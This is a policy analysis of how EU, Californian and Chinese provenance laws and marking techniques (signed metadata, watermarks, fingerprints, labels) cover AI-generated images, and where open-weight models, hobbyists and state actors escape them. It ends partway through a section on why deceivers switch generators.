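# Limits of provenance mandates for AI-generated images: unmarked open-weight generators and state actors

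## How AI images are marked and who makes them

An AI image generator is a program that makes a picture from a written request (the prompt) or changes a picture that the user supplies. People use these programs for advertising, illustration and jokes, and some use them for fraud and propaganda. Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) observed in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that people often can no longer tell AI-generated images from real ones. Governments have responded with laws about provenance, which is information about where an image came from. The European Union, California and China all have provenance mandates, laws that require AI-generated content to carry information showing that AI made or altered it.

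Provenance mandates work through companies. A regulator can find and fine the firm behind a popular image app, but it has much less power over a person who runs a downloaded model at home, and almost none over a foreign government with its own tools. A mandate therefore covers only part of the supply of deceptive images. This raises the questions of how large that part is and how useful it is to mark it while the rest circulates unmarked.

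### From prompt to feed

When someone generates an image on a website run by Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the FLUX image models, the model runs on the company's computers. According to the company's *C2PA and Content Credentials in FLUX outputs*, a signing service marks the image file before the user receives it. The service computes a hash of the pixels, a short string of characters that changes if any pixel changes. It puts the hash in a record with the time, the model's name and a statement that AI generated the image. It then signs the record with the company's digital certificate and stores it in the image file. The service can also add an invisible watermark to the pixels.

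Marking is easiest at this point because one company controls both the model and the file. Once the user saves the picture, nobody maintains the mark. Cropping or compressing the picture changes the pixels, so the hash no longer matches. A screenshot is a new file without the record. Social media platforms often strip such records from uploads automatically to save bandwidth and protect privacy, as Rijsbosch and colleagues note. A watermark is more likely to survive because it is in the pixels themselves.

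The platform is well placed to read a mark because it receives the file before its audience does. If its software looks for marks at upload and finds one, the platform can put a notice next to the post. If it does not look, or looks for a different kind of mark, the flooded station appears in the feed like any other photograph. A journalist or fact-checker can still run a copy through a verification tool later, though by then the copy may have been saved and reposted several times. In *SYNTHID-IMAGE*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), the Google engineers who built the SynthID watermark, expect social media, search engines and collectors of training data to check most of what people share on the web. They predict that detectors may therefore run orders of magnitude more often than the software that adds the marks.

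### Four marking techniques

**Signed metadata** is the record in the example above. Metadata is any information in a file besides its pixels, and anyone can edit or delete ordinary metadata. The signature makes tampering visible. The main standard, publicly called Content Credentials, comes from an industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A successful check establishes that a recognised company signed the file, that the pixels have not changed since, and that the signer declared the image AI-generated. It does not reveal who requested the image or the prompt they used, because Black Forest Labs leaves both out of the record. Anyone can check a file with free tools, but each tool has its own list of trusted signers and flags any signer not on it.

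An image can easily lose its credential. When a tool finds none, it cannot determine whether the image is a real photograph, the output of a generator that never signed it, or a signed AI image that lost its credential when it was shared on a social network. Although a credential is good evidence of an image's origin, its absence is almost no evidence either way.

**Imperceptible watermarks** are pixel patterns that people cannot see but a matching detector can read. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a general scheme. The provider holds a secret key and chooses a message, such as the model's name. An encoder adds redundancy to the message so that it can still be read if some bits are corrupted. Software then uses the key to turn the encoded message into a faint pattern and adds it to the image. The detector scores how well a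 suspect image's pixels match the expected pattern and reports a watermark if the score exceeds a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more damaged watermarks but also causes more false alarms on ordinary photographs. In their benchmark, Gowal and colleagues set every detector to a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, or a thousand false alarms per million unmarked photographs.

A developer can add a watermark while an image is being generated or after it is finished. Most image models start from random noise and refine it step by step into a picture, and a developer can hide the watermark's pattern in that starting noise. SynthID uses a separate program to add the pattern to the finished picture. (Cao and colleagues class SynthID among watermarks added during generation, but its builders describe it as coming afterwards.) A separate program works with any generator, which suits a company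 with many products, but it leaves the image model itself without a watermark. By October 2025, Google had marked more than ten billion images and video frames this way.

A detected watermark proves that someone holding the key marked the image or that someone forged the mark. A forger could copy a watermark onto a genuine photograph to make it look synthetic. Google's engineers designed SynthID to withstand everyday changes such as compression, resizing and filters, but they say perfect security against deliberate attack is impossible. Watermarks can also be hard to check, because while some developers publish their detectors, others keep them private to make attacks harder. In October 2025 only trusted testers could use Google's verification service. According to Rijsbosch and colleagues, Meta did not share the model that detects its watermark. A fact-checker with a suspect image may therefore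 need a different detector for each company, and permission to use it.

In **fingerprinting**, the provider computes a compact description of each picture it generates and stores it in a database, leaving the picture unchanged. To check a suspect copy, someone computes its fingerprint and searches the database for a match. YouTube's Content ID system finds copyrighted material in the same way. Unlike the hash in a C2PA record, the fingerprint has to stay nearly the same when the picture is shrunk or loses a corner, and designers choose how much change it tolerates. Sharing the picture cannot remove the fingerprint, which is stored outside the file. A match shows that the provider's records hold this picture or a very similar one. Only someone with access to the database can search it, and images from a generator that keeps no records cannot be matched.

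**Visible labels** are the only technique that an ordinary viewer can read unaided. Some are part of the picture, such as a logo in the corner, and others are notices that a platform shows beside it. A logo remains until somebody crops it out or paints over it, but a platform's notice is lost when a user saves the picture and posts it elsewhere. Neither proves much alone, since anyone can paste a logo onto a real photograph, and a platform's notice is only as reliable as the mark or user declaration it is based on. Rijsbosch and colleagues add that nobody can guarantee that the average user understands a label.

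Providers often combine these techniques. C2PA allows a tool to use a watermark or fingerprint to recover a stripped record stored elsewhere, but Black Forest Labs warns that recovery is not certain. Cao and colleagues report that OpenAI relies on C2PA metadata, while Meta uses visible and invisible watermarks along with C2PA labels.

All four need the cooperation of whoever runs the generator or posts the image. The alternative is a forensic detector, software that judges whether an image is synthetic from its content alone, without a mark or anyone's cooperation. Gowal and colleagues consider such detectors generally less reliable, though they are not neutral because they built a rival technique. Even a correct verdict usually does not identify which generator made the image.

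### Hosted and open-weight generators

With a hosted generator, users reach the model only through the provider's website, app or programming interface. OpenAI, for example, offers its image model to all ChatGPT users and, through a programming interface, to developers (*Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5*). The user sends a prompt and gets back a finished file, to which OpenAI has already applied any marking it chose. The user can't prevent this marking, though they can damage it afterwards.

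An open-weight generator is an image model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run on their own hardware. Separate software normally marks the image after the model generates it, and users who run the model themselves can skip that step. In the instructions for its FLUX.2 code, Black Forest Labs describes the invisible watermark as "an option" and recommends that users add metadata such as C2PA. The company does not share its signing certificate, so a user who wants to sign images from a downloaded FLUX model has to obtain a certificate and set up a signing system. Many images made with no intent to deceive will be unsigned for that reason alone.

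How an image is marked therefore depends on who runs the model. Black Forest Labs, which released FLUX 3 Image Klein in October 2026, attaches a signed record to images made through its own interface, but its signing system doesn't cover images made by running the same model on a home computer. Many websites and apps run other developers' open-weight models as hosted services for paying customers, and the operators of those services control the marking.

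Makers of open-weight models have some influence over how their models are used after download. Black Forest Labs (2026) attaches licences that prohibit unlawful use and require filters, and it links to C2PA from the pages where developers download the weights. Enforcing a licence, however, requires finding the person who broke it. Researchers, including some at Meta, have also worked on embedding watermarks during generation. Rijsbosch and colleagues think this approach could prove valuable for open-source models.

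### The open-weight models of late 2026

A mandate on good generators would cover most of the images that matter if unmarked generators made poor pictures. Image quality is usually measured by a public ranking based on blind votes. Visitors to Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* see two images made from the same prompt, without the models' names, and choose the one they prefer. The site converts the votes into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The table gives the late September 2026 scores of some leading open-weight models, with one older model for comparison.

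| Open-weight model | Maker | Country | Released | Score | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Image-2.1 | Alibaba | China | September 2026 | 1035 | 18 |
| Ideogram 4.0 (Quality) | Ideogram | Canada | June 2026 | 1011 | 35 |
| FLUX.2 dev | Black Forest Labs | Germany | November 2025 | 1000 | 41 |
| Ming-Image-0.1-Design | InclusionAI (Ant Group) | China | September 2026 | 996 | 46 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 Instruct | Tencent | China | January 2026 | 994 | 47 |
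| Cosmos3-Super-Text2Image (agentic) | NVIDIA | United States | May 2026 | 993 | 48 |
| HiDream-O1-Image | HiDream | China | May 2026 | 979 | 64 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | Stability AI | United Kingdom | October 2024 | 839 | 130 |

The best hosted model, OpenAI's GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, scored 1195. Under the standard Elo formula, its 160-point lead over Qwen-Image-2.1 means voters would prefer its image about 72% of the time. Open-weight models trail the best hosted models by roughly a year. Qwen-Image-2.1 scored higher than every model on the list from before November 2025, though its lead over ByteDance's Seedream 4.0, from September 2025, is within the margin of error. It would win about 80% of the time against OpenAI's DALL·E 3, a leading hosted model of 2023.

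Two newer releases have probably narrowed the gap with hosted models. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Image Klein* (2026) reports that the model beat Qwen-Image-2.1 and two closed models in the company's own tests. In November the Chinese company MiniMax released the weights of H3-Image. The model also edits existing pictures and accepts up to 16 reference images at once, according to TechNode's *MiniMax releases H3-Image weights, says model can generate 4K images* (2026). Within days it ranked first among open-weight models on Artificial Analysis for both generation and editing, according to 爱范儿's *MiniMax H3-Image 发布后，登顶AA文生图、图像编辑开放权重双榜* (2026). Hosted models still lead overall. On Arena, another ranking by blind vote, ByteDance's Seedream 5.5 was the highest-ranked Chinese image model in the last week of November, at eleventh place, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). Every Chinese open-weight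 model on that list therefore ranked lower.

These scores are an imperfect measure of how well a model's images can deceive, because voters choose the picture they like better and the prompts don't ask for fake news photographs. A hoax image only has to look real at a glance on a phone screen, which is easier than beating OpenAI's models in a vote. Rijsbosch and colleagues wrote in 2025 that people often could not tell AI images from real ones, and the best open-weight model now outscores every ranked system that existed then.

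Hardware is not much of an obstacle either. FLUX 3 Image Klein runs on consumer graphics cards with as little as 8 gigabytes of memory, and on a mid-range gaming card it produces a one-megapixel image in under nine seconds.

### Who makes deceptive images

Whether someone uses a hosted or an open-weight generator depends on their skill, money and legal risk. These factors help separate casual hoaxers, organised commercial deceivers and state-linked operations, although these groups can overlap. For example, a marketing firm that fakes images for a government client belongs to the last two.

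Casual hoaxers want a laugh, an argument or a few thousand shares. They have a phone and no budget, and they use whatever app is at hand. Courts could in principle reach most of them, but few authorities would pursue someone over one fake picture. A mandate should work best on this group because the provider marks the image whether or not the hoaxer knows or cares, and no authority has to pursue the hoaxer. It fails if the app is a small site that runs an open-weight model without marking its images, or if someone takes a screenshot and accidentally removes the metadata.

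Commercial deceivers sell things such as investment schemes with a celebrity's face on them or holiday flats that do not exist. They need images in bulk, and a profitable fraud can easily pay for a gaming computer and someone who knows how to run a model. Fraud is already a crime, and many fraudsters work from a different country than their victims, so a further duty to mark images is unlikely to deter them. Because they do respond to costs, a fraud ring will have a reason to give up a convenient hosted generator once platforms start to block or label marked images, but not while those images still earn money.

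A state-linked operation is a covert or deceptive influence campaign that investigators attribute to a government or its contractors. It can have salaried staff and its own hardware, and it can adapt an open-weight model or, if the government is rich enough, train a new one. A regulator in the target country cannot usefully fine a foreign intelligence service, and the government at home is unlikely to punish an operation it commissioned. Such operations may still use hosted generators, because their staff work to deadlines and a chat app is quicker to use than a model on their own server.

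These groups can switch generators, so counting who uses which one today is not enough. Displacement is the movement of deceptive users from marked generators to unmarked ones because of a mandate. Residual supply is the deceptive synthetic images that carry no readable mark even though a mandate is in force. It includes images from users who switched, images from users who already used unmarked generators, and images that lost their marks before reaching the feed. The number of these images is a poor measure of their harm, since one forged photograph from a well-run campaign, posted in the week of an election, could do more harm than thousands of jokes.

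## What the laws require and whom they leave out

A provenance mandate has to make someone responsible for the mark on an AI-generated image. That can be the company that offers the generator, the person who uses it, or a business that hosts or distributes the model or the image. The choice determines who can still legally make unmarked AI images.

Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watermarking*, searched legislative databases for American and European texts on labelling AI content from January 2022 to the start of January 2025. Of the 43 they found, 32 came from US states, ten from Congress and one, the AI Act, from the European Union. Only seven became law. Twenty-six of the 43 texts require users of AI tools to disclose that they used AI, 14 require providers to mark what their models produce, and seven forbid anyone to remove a disclosure. Some texts impose more than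 one of these duties, and 22 set no penalty.

The most popular option, a duty on users, is weak against deception because it relies on deceivers to disclose what they are doing. It makes more sense for election and political messages, the subject of 17 of the bills, because campaigns are identifiable and have lawyers. A duty on providers avoids relying on users' honesty but depends on the provider's control over the generator. As Fábrega and colleagues point out, the company that created an open model may not be the one that hosts it, and the host may have modified it. It may then be unclear who is responsible for unlabelled images. Bans on removing marks can cover accidents, such as when compressing an image destroys its mark, yet only Ohio's bill limited its ban to people who meant to conceal that AI made the content.

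Most of the 43 texts were bills that expired at the end of a legislative session, so the counts reflect what lawmakers have proposed more than what the law now requires. The EU, California and China have rules in force, and each treats downloadable models differently.

### The European Union regulates systems

Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers of AI systems that generate images, audio, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. Their methods must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. The duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but an amendment gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December 2026. Images generated before August need no mark, and neither do the results of standard editing, such as minor corrections to a photograph.

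The duty has no minimum number of users, so a two-person company with an image app has to mark its output just as Google does. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the percentage applies once turnover passes €500 million. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower figure applies, so a start-up with a turnover of €2 million would pay at most €60,000.

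The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how the Commission interprets Article 50. They aren't binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission approved their content on 20 July 2026, but under its *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), they were to apply only after formal adoption in all language versions. That has probably happened, since the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes them as adopted and offers them in 23 of the EU's 24 official languages.

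The AI Act exempts much free and open-source software from its other rules, but not from Article 50, so someone who releases an open-source image system has to mark its output. The Act's preamble distinguishes a model from a system, treating the model as a component that becomes part of a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. According to the guidelines, the makers of open-source components, including models, have no duty under Article 50, though the European Commission encourages them to build in marking where that is proportionate and feasible. A developer can therefore publish a file of weights without marking anything, but has to mark every image if it puts the same weights behind a public web page. Reed Smith, a law firm, notes that the final guidelines draw this distinction more sharply than the draft did.

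Some releases are hard to classify. Black Forest Labs publishes its FLUX.2 weights alongside code that runs them and can add an invisible watermark. The company could argue that it supplies components for others to assemble. A regulator could answer that anyone with a suitable computer can type in a prompt and get a picture, which is all an image system does. Even if the regulator were right, open-weight developers could avoid the duty by publishing only the weights and leaving volunteers to write the code.

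The law can still cover a generator whose weights are open. A company that modifies an existing image system, for example by training it on new data, and offers it under its own name becomes a provider and has to mark the output. The many websites that run other developers' models for their customers generally have the same duty, because each offers its own system to the public. The law leaves a gap when people run the weights themselves.

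The marking duty may also miss some providers outside the EU. The Act covers a foreign provider if people use its system's output in the EU. The guidelines add that incidental, unforeseeable or unauthorised use should not by itself trigger the duty for a foreign provider that never offered its system there. This sensibly protects a Brazilian company whose customer sends one picture to a cousin in Lisbon, but it also lets a foreign site with no stated interest in Europe argue that the duty doesn't apply to it. Authorities can still treat the unmarked images as non-compliant, although the images would remain unmarked.

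#### Professional and private users

Article 50(4) separately requires deployers, the people and organisations that use an AI system under their own authority, to tell viewers when an image is a deep fake. A deep fake is AI content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Under the guidelines, this duty also applies to a company abroad that posts deep fakes on the open internet, because it has foreseen that Europeans will see them.

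Fraudsters count as professional users, because the guidelines treat any activity that regularly brings in money as professional. A gang that advertises nonexistent holiday flats with realistic AI photographs therefore violates the AI Act as well as criminal law. If the gang developed its own generator, it could also count as a provider and have to add machine-readable marks to its images.

Under the Commission's guidelines, people who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and spread them on social media have no duty to label them. The law firm William Fry read the exemption more narrowly. It argued that sharing a deep fake of a local politician to criticise the politician's decisions would not be exempt, because it could influence public debate. If the Commission's reading holds, most casual hoaxers in Europe need not disclose that their pictures are AI-generated. The Act would then require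 only the provider's machine-readable mark, and an image from a model run on someone's own computer may have no provider to add it.

Article 50 requires companies to mark AI-generated images, but it does not require social media platforms to preserve those marks when they only distribute other people's images. The Commission strongly encourages platforms to do so and to help users detect AI content, and other laws, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, may require more of them.

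### What the Code of Practice adds

The AI Act leaves the choice of marking technique open, though its preamble lists examples such as watermarks, metadata and fingerprints. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, provided the details in June 2026. Providers who sign the voluntary Code can use it to show that they comply with Article 50, while others must show this another way. The Commission had confirmed the Code as adequate for showing compliance by the end of July, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *EU AI Act* (2026).

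Signatories must mark every image with both digitally signed metadata and an imperceptible watermark. The drafters concluded that no single technique currently meets the Act's four requirements. Fingerprinting is optional and is not enough on its own. Forensic detectors are also optional because the drafters did not consider them mature enough.

The Code requires marks that people can check. Signatories must test whether detection still works after cropping, compression, a screenshot or printing and scanning, and must also assess deliberate attacks. They must offer a free detection tool. A provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very many requests, but never fact-checkers, journalists, researchers or regulators. The tool would remove one of the fact-checker's problems, the need for special permission.

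The other problem, having to try a different detector for each company, should shrink by 2 February 2027. By then signatories must make their watermark detectors interoperable by doing at least one of four things: adopting a common method for querying one another's detectors, adding a public signpost to each image that identifies the right detector, building a shared detection service, or proposing a comparable solution. If this works, a newsroom will be able to check an image against many compliant generators at once, although a negative result will still prove little.

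The Code's requirements are much weaker for downloaded models. Signatories normally have to forbid users to remove or tamper with metadata marks, although the Code acknowledges that "downstream compliance and enforcement cannot be guaranteed". For systems and models under free and open-source licences, signatories need only say in the documentation that leaving the marks in place is good practice. A binding prohibition could conflict with these licences, which let people modify the software as they like, so the users most able to remove the marks are only advised to keep them.

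Digital signatures are also harder to trust when the software runs on a customer's computer. A signature is trustworthy only while its private key stays secret. A company can guard the key on its own server, but if it ships the key with the software, the customer may be able to extract it and sign anything. The Code therefore excuses signatories from keeping the key confidential where the setting does not allow it, such as in local deployment, but still requires them to sign. A signature from a home computer may meet the Code's requirements and still be weak evidence, because someone else could have copied the key.

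Model makers can join the Code voluntarily, and its drafters encourage them to build watermarking into the model itself so that downstream companies inherit it. If these watermarks survived modification, they would also appear in images made by home users, whom Article 50 does not cover. Laboratory tests can determine whether they survive, but the law does not require model makers to include them.

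### California's user threshold and hosting rule

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, the same day as Article 50. It applies to anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than one million monthly visitors or users. These "covered providers" must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create, offer users a visible one, and supply a free detection tool. The hidden disclosure must be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, to the extent technically feasible.

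California's monthly-user threshold makes its law easy to enforce against OpenAI or Google, but it exempts a small site that runs an open-weight model without marking its images until the site becomes popular. The EU's rules cover such a site if it serves Europeans. The threshold is also hard to apply to downloadable models, because a developer can count downloads but cannot see how many people use the copies each month. One copy may serve thousands of a company's customers or go unused.

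Under the Act, a covered provider that licenses its system must require licensees by contract to keep the system able to add the hidden disclosure. If the provider learns that a licensee has disabled this ability, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. This could work between two companies that have a contract and can contact each other. It would do little about an anonymous person who downloaded the model, because the provider would have to learn of the change and find the person who made it.

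The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) contains the only rule in the three jurisdictions that directly targets the distribution of weights. From 1 January 2027, it forbids a site that lets Californians download a generative AI system's source code or weights to "knowingly make available" a system that does not place the required disclosures. The duty falls on a small number of identifiable businesses instead of on every user. Hugging Face, the best-known site of this kind, hosts more than a million models, and removing one would make it harder for casual users to find.

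The rule's effect depends on the word "knowingly", which the bill does not define. A site knows what it offers if an uploader advertises a model as free of watermarks, or if the Attorney General writes to say that a particular model adds none. But a typical fine-tuned model comes with no statement about marking, and the site's staff may know that many such models add no marks without knowing whether this one does. If the law requires knowledge of the particular model, the site has a reason not to test uploads, whereas if general awareness is enough, it would have to test an enormous collection or remove much of it. The bill includes no duty to inspect uploads, no complaint procedure and no deadline for removal, so courts would have little help in choosing between these readings.

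The rule also leaves unclear which models it covers. It refers to disclosures "pursuant to" the section of the Act that binds covered providers, those with more than a million monthly users. A narrow reading would let a site host a small developer's unmarked model because the Act never required that developer to add a disclosure. A broad reading would require every hosted system to add the kind of disclosures that section describes. The broad reading would do far more to reduce the remaining supply of unmarked models, but it would give the host of a student's experimental model a duty that the student does not have.

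Compliance is harder to judge when separate software adds the watermark. If a developer uploads weights with a program that adds a watermark by default but lets users switch it off, the hosting site could reasonably say that the system places disclosures. The same weights uploaded without the program might violate the rule, even though a determined user could make the same unmarked picture from either upload.

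The drafting is also loose. The bill defines a "GenAI hosting platform" but places the duty on a "GenAI system hosting platform", though a court would probably treat these as the same thing. The penalty clause may matter more, because its rule on daily violations omits hosting sites. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and every day counts as a new violation for covered providers, large online platforms and camera makers. A covered provider that ignored the law for a year would therefore owe about $1.8 million. Prosecutors could argue that each model or each download on a hosting site is a violation, but if they failed, the site would owe $5,000 for a model that it left online all year.

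Even a strict version of the bill would come too late to remove models already in circulation, because people keep copies on their own disks and can pass them on through file-sharing networks. The bill can slow the spread of new unmarked models and make existing ones less convenient to get, which would hinder impatient hoaxers more than a fraud ring with technical skills.

The bill also fills the gap that the AI Act leaves on platforms. From January 2027, social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging platforms and search engines with more than two million monthly users must check for provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard and show users what they find. They may not knowingly strip this data where keeping it is technically feasible. Images from compliant generators should then reach users with their signed records intact far more often, but platforms will have no provenance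 data to show for images that never had a record.

### China's labels and what users can ask for

China's *Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content* took effect on 1 September 2025. They distinguish explicit labels, which people can see or hear, from implicit labels in the file's metadata. The implicit label must state that the content is synthetic, identify the service provider by name or code, and give the content a reference number. The Measures encourage watermarks but do not require them. A fully compliant image can therefore lose its only compulsory machine-readable mark when someone takes a screenshot of it.

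Article 9 of the Measures lets a provider leave out the visible label when a user asks, perhaps for an advertisement, if the user agreement makes clear that the user is then responsible for labelling. The provider must also keep, for at least six months, a record of who received the image. The exception covers only the visible label, so the metadata must still identify the image as synthetic. Someone could misuse the exception to get an unlabelled image for deception, but the provider would have their name on record.

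The Measures also bind users, app stores and platforms. Users who post synthetic content must declare it, and nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide a label, or supply tools for doing so. App stores must ask whether an app generates synthetic content and check its labelling. Platforms must check uploaded files for the implicit label. If a platform finds no label and no user declaration but detects other signs of AI generation, it must add a notice that the content is suspected to be synthetic.

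This last rule is the only one in the three regimes that can cover an unmarked image from a dishonest user. It relies on forensic detection, which the EU Code's drafters judged immature. A detector that misses many AI images will leave them without a notice, and false positives will put official-looking notices on real photographs, casting doubt on them.

The Measures apply to online services in China, not to model weights themselves. Alibaba must label images that its apps make for Chinese users. The Measures don't apply when someone in Lyon runs a downloaded copy of Alibaba's Qwen-Image-2.1, because no Chinese service is involved. Several of the best open-weight generators come from China, so one of the world's strictest labelling regimes has little effect on the images these models produce abroad.

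### One set of weights under three laws

Suppose a developer in Canada publishes the weights of an image model. A stranger in Brazil fine-tunes the model to make convincing news photographs and uploads the new weights to a model-sharing site. A third person downloads them, uses them at home to make a picture of a flooded railway station, and posts it for fun. The table shows who has a duty if this third person and the audience are in the EU, California or China.

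| Party | European Union | California | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer of the original weights | None for a model alone | Hidden disclosure, if the system has over one million monthly users | None without an online service in China |
| Stranger who fine-tunes them | None for a model alone | Same threshold, plus any licence terms | None without an online service in China |
| Person who runs them at home | None for purely personal use | None | Declare the image as synthetic when posting it |
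| Site that hosts the weights | None under Article 50 | From January 2027, not knowingly offer systems that place no disclosures | No rule specific to weights |
| Platform that shows the image | Encouraged to preserve marks | From January 2027, find and show standard provenance data | Check metadata and label suspected synthetic content |

In the EU, nobody in this chain has to mark the image. The same is true in California unless the original model is popular enough to make its developer a covered provider. Even then, the developer's duty concerns its own system, and the stranger's version may no longer add a disclosure. In China, the person at home has to declare the image, but this duty is easy to enforce only if the person is honest or the platform's detector works.

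Small changes in the facts would create a legal duty, even if the images stayed the same. If the stranger in Brazil opens a website where Europeans can use the fine-tuned model, the stranger becomes a provider under the AI Act and has to mark every image. If the person at home earns a regular income from fake news pictures, that person becomes a deployer and has to label deep fakes, with a label that viewers can see but that need not be machine-readable. The duties depend on whether someone runs a service or a business, because services and businesses have customers, bank accounts and addresses that an authority can find.

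Exempting hobbyists is a reasonable way to write an enforceable law. Requiring every hobbyist to install a signing system would burden many harmless people, and anyone intent on deception could still switch it off. But anyone who looks like a harmless hobbyist can use the exemption too.

### Governments

Suppose that the person who makes the image of the flooded station works for a foreign intelligence agency that wants to discredit a European government. On paper, the AI Act might apply to the agency, because public authorities can be providers and deployers, and an agency abroad that posts deep fakes on the open internet can foresee a European audience. If the agency built its own generator, it could be required to add both a machine-readable mark and a visible label.

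The agency could invoke Article 2(3) of the Act, which excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation uses them. The article also excludes systems not offered in the EU if their output is used there exclusively for such purposes. The agency could argue that its campaign serves its own country's national security. A European regulator could reply that the national security exclusion exists partly because the EU's treaties leave security to member states, and that it was never meant to protect hostile governments. That reply is plausible but might not succeed, because the article does not specify whose national security it means.

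The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, which depends on the system's purpose rather than on who operates it. A company that sells an image generator to the general public must still mark its output, even if some of its customers are soldiers. A private contractor can benefit from the exclusion if it runs a system solely for a military client.

The Act also has a narrower exception for law enforcement. Authorities may use unmarked AI content to detect, prevent, investigate or prosecute crimes, for example in an undercover investigation, if EU or national law authorises it and protects the rights of others. The European Commission interprets this as covering public bodies other than the police, but the exception does not apply when they use the same system for other purposes. A non-EU intelligence service cannot rely on its own country's laws, because only EU or member state law can authorise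 the use.

Governments often hire contractors, and under the guidelines the deployer is whoever controls the use of AI. A ministry that directs freelancers to generate images on its behalf is the deployer, but if it orders a campaign from a marketing firm and leaves the choice and use of AI to the firm, only the firm is. Hiring a firm this way could let a government avoid being named. It could also help a regulator, because a marketing firm with European clients has more to lose from a fine than a spy agency does.

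California's and China's labelling rules have no military exclusion, but their duties to mark images also leave out generators that governments use only internally. California's duty applies only to publicly accessible systems with more than a million monthly users, and a government's private generator meets neither condition. China's Measures require online services to mark images, and a state body that makes images with its own internal tool does not offer such a service. Its staff would still have to declare the images if they posted them on a Chinese platform.

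Better drafting of these laws would do little to restrain state actors, because enforcement would still fail. A regulator would first have to prove which government was behind an anonymous account, then fine a body that has no turnover, is probably immune in foreign courts and would not pay. Mandates affect state operators mainly when their staff use a commercial hosted generator, because the company must mark the image regardless of who requested it.

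## What a partial mandate can achieve in theory

For a machine-readable mark to expose a deceptive image, four things have to go right. The deceiver has to prefer a compliant generator, one that marks its output as the law requires. The deceiver must not abandon it because of the marks. The mark has to survive until the image reaches its audience, and then somebody has to read it and act, for example by labelling the post or taking it down. Multiplying the four chances gives the share of deceptive images that marks expose:

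exposed share = c × (1 − d) × s × r

The share of deceptive images that would come from compliant generators if nobody changed tools because of the law is c. Displacement, d, is the fraction of those images that are made with unmarked generators instead. Of the images still made with compliant generators, a fraction s keep a readable mark, and r is the chance that someone reads a surviving mark and acts on it. The table applies the formula to three kinds of deceiver, using invented numbers.

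| Deceiver | c | d | s | r | Exposed share | Exposed share if s and r were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual hoaxers | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 22% | 56% |
| Commercial deceivers | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 7% | 24% |
| State-linked operation | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1% | 3% |

Each of the hoaxers' four chances is at least one half, yet marks expose fewer than a quarter of their images. Sturdier watermarks raise s and more attentive platforms raise r, but neither can raise the exposed share above c × (1 − d), shown in the last column. For the state-linked operation that limit is 3%, so even a perfect watermark on every compliant generator would leave at least 97% of its images unexposed.

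An average over all deceivers can hide this. Suppose hoaxers make 800 of 1,000 deceptive images, commercial deceivers make 190 and a state makes 10. Marks expose about 19% of the total, and probably none of the state's ten. If a commercial image does ten times as much harm as a hoax, and a state's image does a hundred times as much, the exposed images account for only 9% of the harm.

### Subtracting what companies would have marked anyway

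The benefit of a mandate is only what it adds to voluntary marking. Suppose half of deceptive images would come from generators that mark their output without any law. With the hoaxers' values for survival and reading, voluntary marking alone would expose 20% of deceptive images. A mandate that raises the covered share to 0.7 and displaces a fifth of that share would expose 22%, a gain of about two percentage points. If displacement exceeded 29%, the mandate would expose fewer images than voluntary marking alone.

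That could only happen if the law also drove people away from generators that were already marking their images, which is unlikely unless platforms start to read the marks. If they do, r also rises. If platforms acted on 30% of surviving marks before the law and 50% afterwards, the gain would be ten points instead of two. Most of that gain would come from platforms reading marks more often, which Article 50 of the EU's AI Act leaves voluntary.

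The real baseline for images is high. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (2025) recorded marks on images from Google, Meta and OpenAI a year before the EU's duty took effect. By May 2026, according to *Dream machine* (2026), competing model companies were adopting Google's SynthID watermark. Some of this marking may be an effect of the law, since the EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and companies had two years to prepare. If so, counting all of it as baseline would understate what the mandate achieved.

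There are also reasons to doubt that voluntary marking would spread much further. *Watermarking Is a No Go* argues that a provider who marks alone is at a competitive disadvantage, because some customers prefer content that nobody can identify as generated. *Position* (2025) similarly finds that text watermarks offer a provider only modest benefits when their sole purpose is to prevent misuse. A mandate removes the competitive disadvantage among the companies it covers, but not between those companies and a foreign site that ignores the law.

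### Who switches generators

People who want an unmarked image can remove the mark or use a generator that doesn't add one. *An Undetectable Watermark for Generative Image Models* (2024) assumes that attackers have weaker tools than the provider, because anyone who can make equally good pictures elsewhere has no need to remove a watermark. The best open-weight models can easily make a convincing news photograph, so this assumption no longer holds for many deceivers. Those who still use marked generators do so out of habit and convenience.

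In a rough model, a deceiver weighs the expected loss from staying with a marked generator against the money and effort needed to switch to an unmarked one. The loss is whatever the exposed images would have earned, and most of the money and effort is spent only once. Suppose a hoaxer plans three fake pictures and values them at $1 each. If 40% of marked images are exposed, the hoaxer expects to lose $1.20, too little to justify spending an evening learning to run a downloaded model. A fraud ring with 1,000 advertisements worth $10 each expects to lose $4,000, so it makes sense for the ring to buy a $2,000 gaming computer to run an unmarked model.

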